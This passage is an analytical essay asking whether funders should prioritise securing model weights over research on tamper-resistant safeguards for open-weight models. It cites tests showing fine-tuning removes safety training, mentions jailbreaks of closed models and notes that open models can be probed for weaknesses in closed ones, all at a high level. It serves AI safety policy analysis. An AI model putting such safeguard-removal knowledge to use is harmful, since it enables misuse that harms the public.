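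A reassuring result may also become out of date. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they acknowledge that better ones, or further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more capable. Attackers can keep trying while the weights are available, using methods that did not exist when the developer ran its test. Most of the tests were harmless proxies for dangerous work. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

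Judging each release only by what it adds also lets small increases accumulate. If each new open model scores two points higher than the best one before it, and every developer considers two points too small to matter, the best open model will be 20 points better after ten releases. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering the absolute level of risk as well. They expect that even small open models may reach the High threshold if progress continues at a similar pace. They argue that releasing such models safely would probably require new approaches, and they cite TAR and the work on self-destructing models among the candidates.

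## Whether low returns justify putting security first

Wallace and colleagues expect that more capable open models will need new kinds of safeguard. If they are right, the poor record of tamper-resistance defences could be a reason either to work harder on them or to spend the money elsewhere. The security-first position favours spending it elsewhere.

1. To remove a model's safety training, an attacker has to alter the model.
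2. Weight security and closed deployment deny attackers the chance to alter it.
3. Research on safeguards that resist alteration has returned little protection for the effort.
4. Developers and funders with limited resources should therefore pay for weight security and closed deployment first.

Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy, comes closest to the conclusion that security should come first. In *Why Security Comes First*, he calls better security at AI companies "even more urgent than safety". But he argues from timing and incentives, not from failed defences, and adds that in practice developers should pursue both at once. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, supports more of the premises in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He said that nobody can align a model in a way that prevents misuse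 once other people have its weights, and he called weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. His evidence was that his group had removed Llama 2's safety training for a few hundred dollars, but that was ordinary refusal training, which was not designed to resist tampering.

The claim of low returns comes from the outside tests. Hossain and colleagues conclude that existing defences do not protect models durably, but they want more research on such defences.

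### Why security might come first

In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says all other protective measures are "for naught" if a terrorist group or rogue state can steal the model. Ladish adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. A developer may have a detailed plan for using a powerful model safely, but a thief under pressure to catch up would probably ignore it. On this view, security deserves priority because so much other safety work depends on it.

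Brundage's main reason for putting security first is timing. He expects AI to speed up much of safety research later, because a reasonably safe AI system could help researchers make its successor safer. Secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between two model generations, and AI can do less to speed them up. Aschenbrenner also thinks that securing model weights needs years of preparation, and that companies will lose less research time if they introduce strict measures gradually than in an emergency.

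Brundage also argues that companies have too little reason to pay for security themselves, because a theft may never become public and much of the harm falls on others. A public funder might therefore achieve more by correcting this shortfall than by paying for work that companies would do anyway.

The timing argument is a good reason to start on security early, but a weaker reason to postpone work on safeguards. Data filtering has a deadline too, because developers have to do it before training. Automated safety research in a few years could not repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

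Strong security could also have the unwelcome effect of encouraging countries to race harder to build advanced AI. The forum post *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* reasons that winning is worth less if the loser can steal the winner's model, and better security makes the lead more durable. The post claims only that this effect is plausible. Aschenbrenner expects the opposite, because a theft would leave two countries level and under pressure to cut corners. Neither gives evidence that would settle the matter.

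### Misuse without altering the model

The first premise is roughly true of removing safety training, but people can misuse a model without removing its safety training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that even heavily protected closed models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, so a developer with perfect weight security would still have to prevent misuse.

Open models can also help people attack closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their providers monitor use. One company's security does not prevent this if another company has published a similar model.

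Customers can sometimes alter a closed model too, through a fine-tuning service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment that weakened the safeguards of both Llama 2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and argues that restricting open weights does not address the more fundamental vulnerability. This understates how much control the provider keeps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is fairer, acknowledging that fine-tuning services expose closed models to the same problem but arguing that removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public. Closed deployment therefore reduces tampering considerably, provided the developer also restricts what customers can do.

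### Past returns and the next million dollars

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion needs something more. The next unit of money or staff has to do more good in security than in research on safeguards. Let B(x) be the protection a field has produced after spending x:

average return = B(x) / x

marginal return = B′(x)

A funder needs to know the marginal return, which is the extra protection from spending slightly more, but the failures of RepNoise, TAR and unlearning are evidence about the average return.

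Security spending can have a high average return even when spending more would achieve little. Suppose a company's first $10 million of security spending cuts its chance of theft from 50% to 20%, and the next $10 million cuts it to 18%. The average return on the $20 million is 1.6 percentage points per million dollars, but the return on the second $10 million is only 0.2 points per million.

Spending on security against the most capable states may well bring low returns. Aschenbrenner reports one security expert's estimate that, even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Reducing the probability to single digits would take something close to a government project. The next million a company spends on security might therefore do a lot to stop criminals but very little to stop a determined state. Some people conclude that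 protection from states is impossible, or would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage calls this view reasonable but rejects it, and thinks model weights are a good target for protection.

The evidence on marginal returns to tamper-resistance research is mixed. Kuo and colleagues added a successful attack to TAR's training, and the attack still worked on most questions afterwards. Rosati and colleagues have proved that defences which only slow an attacker's training cannot guarantee security, so more money for that approach would probably achieve little. But they present the proof as a way to steer researchers from dead ends towards cryptographic methods and changes to a model's architecture. Results for defences that only slow training provide little evidence about how well these alternatives would work.

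Poor testing may also have wasted some of the earlier effort. If a developer tunes a defence until it passes a weak test, much of the work goes into passing the test rather than improving protection. Stronger shared tests such as TAMPERBENCH give researchers a better target, so the same money might now buy more protection. These tests might also show sooner that an approach is hopeless, which would save later funders money.

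Most of the failed defences were applied after pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this focus partly explains why the field has struggled. Their models trained on filtered data did better, although other groups' tests found smaller benefits. The failures are therefore a poor argument against safety research in general. They provide almost no evidence about monitoring, resistance to hostile prompts or ways of testing dangerous abilities, all of which a closed developer needs. The tests measure whether people can deliberately remove a safeguard, so they also leave open whether a model's own aims are sound.

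The two kinds of work also differ greatly in cost. Ladish guessed that security against leading states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this was not a careful estimate. For a hypothetical company with a $1 billion budget, that is about $333 million, or 700 times the $476,000 computing contract that paid for the pretraining in O'Brien's study. Such a company could fund several studies of that size without noticeably reducing its security budget. The choice is harder for a small public or charitable funder, which might be able to afford only one such project. Even then, experts may not be able to switch between the two kinds of work, because someone who secures data centres can't necessarily design training methods.

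### How anyone would know that security works

Outsiders can't test weight security the way they tested TAR. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says companies' security levels are not public and gives her own estimates.

A company can hire people to try to break in, but Ladish explains that passing such a test gives only limited reassurance because the best state attackers are more skilled than the best testers for hire. State attackers can also do things that testers legally can't, such as planting spies among the staff or compromising a supplier's software. The company therefore learns only how it fares against a weaker attacker than the one it most fears. TAR's developers had much the same problem when their test attacks resembled the ones used in training.

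The available examples conflict on how well organisations can protect valuable secrets. Ladish says the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone, yet Chinese hackers stole many of the designs, partly by entering through less secure contractors. Aschenbrenner's counterexample is quantitative trading firms, which have mostly kept their secrets even though an employee could give away a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. A funder cannot estimate from either example how much an extra million dollars would reduce the chance of losing a model's weights.

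Changes in estimated security levels give a crude measure of progress. Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by February 2024, when Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between RAND's levels SL2 and SL3. Recent reports put Anthropic and OpenAI at about level three. If these estimates use the same scale, the companies have gained less than one level since early 2024. The estimates are informal, and a small change in level could still stop many attackers, but they do not show the high returns that the argument for putting security first depends on.

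The comparison between tamper resistance and security is uneven because outsiders have broken tamper-resistance defences but have rarely been allowed to test security measures. RepNoise and TAR also looked much better before they were re-evaluated, so security measures might look worse after similar tests. Even so, there are good reasons to expect isolated storage and access controls to help, and established industries have long experience with both.

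### When partial resistance is worth having

A defence that many attackers can beat may still be useful if it stops other attackers or slows them down. The International AI Safety Report observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the main concern is highly motivated attackers. Qi and colleagues also count protection against accidental removal as progress.

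A defence's value depends on what it makes attackers do. Extra fine-tuning steps add little expense, but having to collect specialised data or hire an expert might stop some attackers altogether.

With open models, attackers can also share their results, so each additional attacker raises the chance of a break, as another run of the same attack would. If a safeguard has a one-in-five chance of holding against each of three independent attackers, it has only a 0.8% chance of holding against all three. Once one of them publishes an altered copy, attackers who would have failed alone can use it, so counting them as stopped exaggerates the protection. A thief is more likely to keep a stolen model private, so sharing matters less for stolen models. But someone who can steal the weights from a well-protected company is probably also better than average at removing safeguards.

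A long enough delay can also be useful. A few extra months, for example, could let software companies fix weaknesses that a new model can exploit. Weight security often only delays attackers too, so anyone who counts that delay as a benefit of security should also count the delay a safeguard provides.

### A worked comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Assume that anyone who obtains a model's weights will try to remove its safeguards, and will misuse the model if they succeed. Let p be the probability that such a person obtains the weights, s the fraction by which security reduces that probability, and r the probability that a safeguard in the weights holds. The probability of misuse is then:

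p × (1 − s) × (1 − r)

Suppose that for a closed model p is 10%, security halves it, and the safeguard holds against a fifth of attackers. For an open model, p is 100% and security can't reduce it.

| Measures in place | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 100% |
| Security only | 5% | 100% |
| Safeguard only | 8% | 80% |
| Both | 4% | 80% |

On the closed model, security saves 5 percentage points and the safeguard saves 2, or only 1 if security is already in place. On the open model, security saves nothing and the safeguard saves 20. The ranking therefore depends first on which model the money is meant to protect.

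Within the closed model, the chance of theft (p) does not affect the ranking, because security alone saves p × s and the safeguard alone saves p × r. The safeguard saves more only if r is greater than s. This could happen if the likely thief is a state that security can barely hinder. If security reduced the chance of theft by only a tenth, it would save 1 point, while the safeguard would save 2. However, the same state would probably be good at removing safeguards, which would lower r as well.

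Cost can also reverse the order. Security gives more protection per dollar only if:

s / cost of security > r / cost of safeguard

With the original figures, security is the better first purchase as long as it costs less than two and a half times as much as the safeguard. Suppose security costs $50 million and the safeguard $5 million. Security then saves 0.1 points per million dollars and the safeguard 0.4, so a funder should buy the safeguard first. Security would still save another 4 points after that, and might also be worth buying.

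Any harm to the product or the research should also count against a safeguard or security measure. A safeguard that damages a model as badly as TAR did could be a poor choice even if the training were free. Security has a similar drawback if it slows researchers down. Aschenbrenner thinks a country should accept a 10% slowdown to protect its lead, but he recognises that a single company might fall behind competitors that won't do the same.

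To compare spending across models, the funder also has to consider how much harm each could do. If misuse of the open model would cause d times as much harm as misuse of the closed one, its safeguard is worth 20d points, compared with 5 for security on the closed model. If the costs are equal, a funder who thinks d is less than one quarter should therefore secure the closed model first. Open models trail closed ones by only months, but the closed model could already have a dangerous ability that the open one still lacks.

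The most effective measure in this example is to keep the open model closed. If its chance of theft were then also 10%, the probability of misuse would fall from 100% to 10%. Most of the benefit in the security-first argument may therefore come from keeping models closed, not from better protection of weights that are already closed. But this assumes that attackers have no comparable open model. If they do, closing this one or adding a safeguard to it would barely reduce misuse, because they can use the unprotected one instead.

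Closed deployment also gives up the benefits of open release, including independent safety research. According to the MAIAM paper, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that pre-emptive action is worth its political drawbacks only when waiting for the first warning would be too late. By that test, it supports early action against a takeover by superintelligent AI but not against criminals who use open models to hack people. However, if the government waits for a warning, nobody can recall the open model that provides it.

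### Other conclusions from the same tests

Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that research on tamper-resistance should continue, because they consider progress tractable and the work crucial if developers are to keep releasing capable open models. They also argue that US developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a company whose model is easy to turn to harmful purposes might be liable for the results. But later attacks on TAR have weakened their main evidence that progress is tractable.

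Hossain and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the opposite evidence. They call better defences "increasingly urgent" because open models are becoming more capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists tamper-resistant unlearning as a priority, alongside data curation and worst-case tests of open models. Urgency is a good reason to look for a solution, but it is not evidence that further spending would find one. The case for continuing is strongest for developers that publish their weights, because they cannot rely on weight security instead.

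Qi and colleagues want researchers to make more modest claims about their defences and test them better. Better testing would cost little compared with security or new defences, since their attacks on TAR needed only four processors each. A funder could require an independent attack of this kind before paying to develop a defence further.

Better testing would also protect against a danger that the worked comparison leaves out. Qi and colleagues warn that flawed evaluations can create a false sense of security and influence decisions about release. Suppose a developer would have kept its model closed, with a 10% chance of misuse, but publishes it because it believes the safeguard is nearly unbreakable. If the safeguard holds against only a fifth of attackers, the exaggerated claim has raised the chance of misuse from 10% to 80%.

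O'Brien and colleagues would shift effort from post-training methods to data filtering, combined with other safeguards. A filtered model can still use hazardous documents that someone supplies, so they see a continuing role for circuit breakers and for monitoring how people use open models. Casper and colleagues also take a broad approach, listing safeguards for every stage of an open model's life, from the choice of training data to monitoring after deployment. Tamper-resistant training is only one item on their list.

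Filtering training data could be worthwhile for closed models even if nobody steals them. O'Brien and colleagues expect that filters on users' prompts will always miss some attacks, and those attacks can extract less from a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. Resistance to tampering could also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable, because tampering usually draws out at least as much hazardous knowledge as prompting does.
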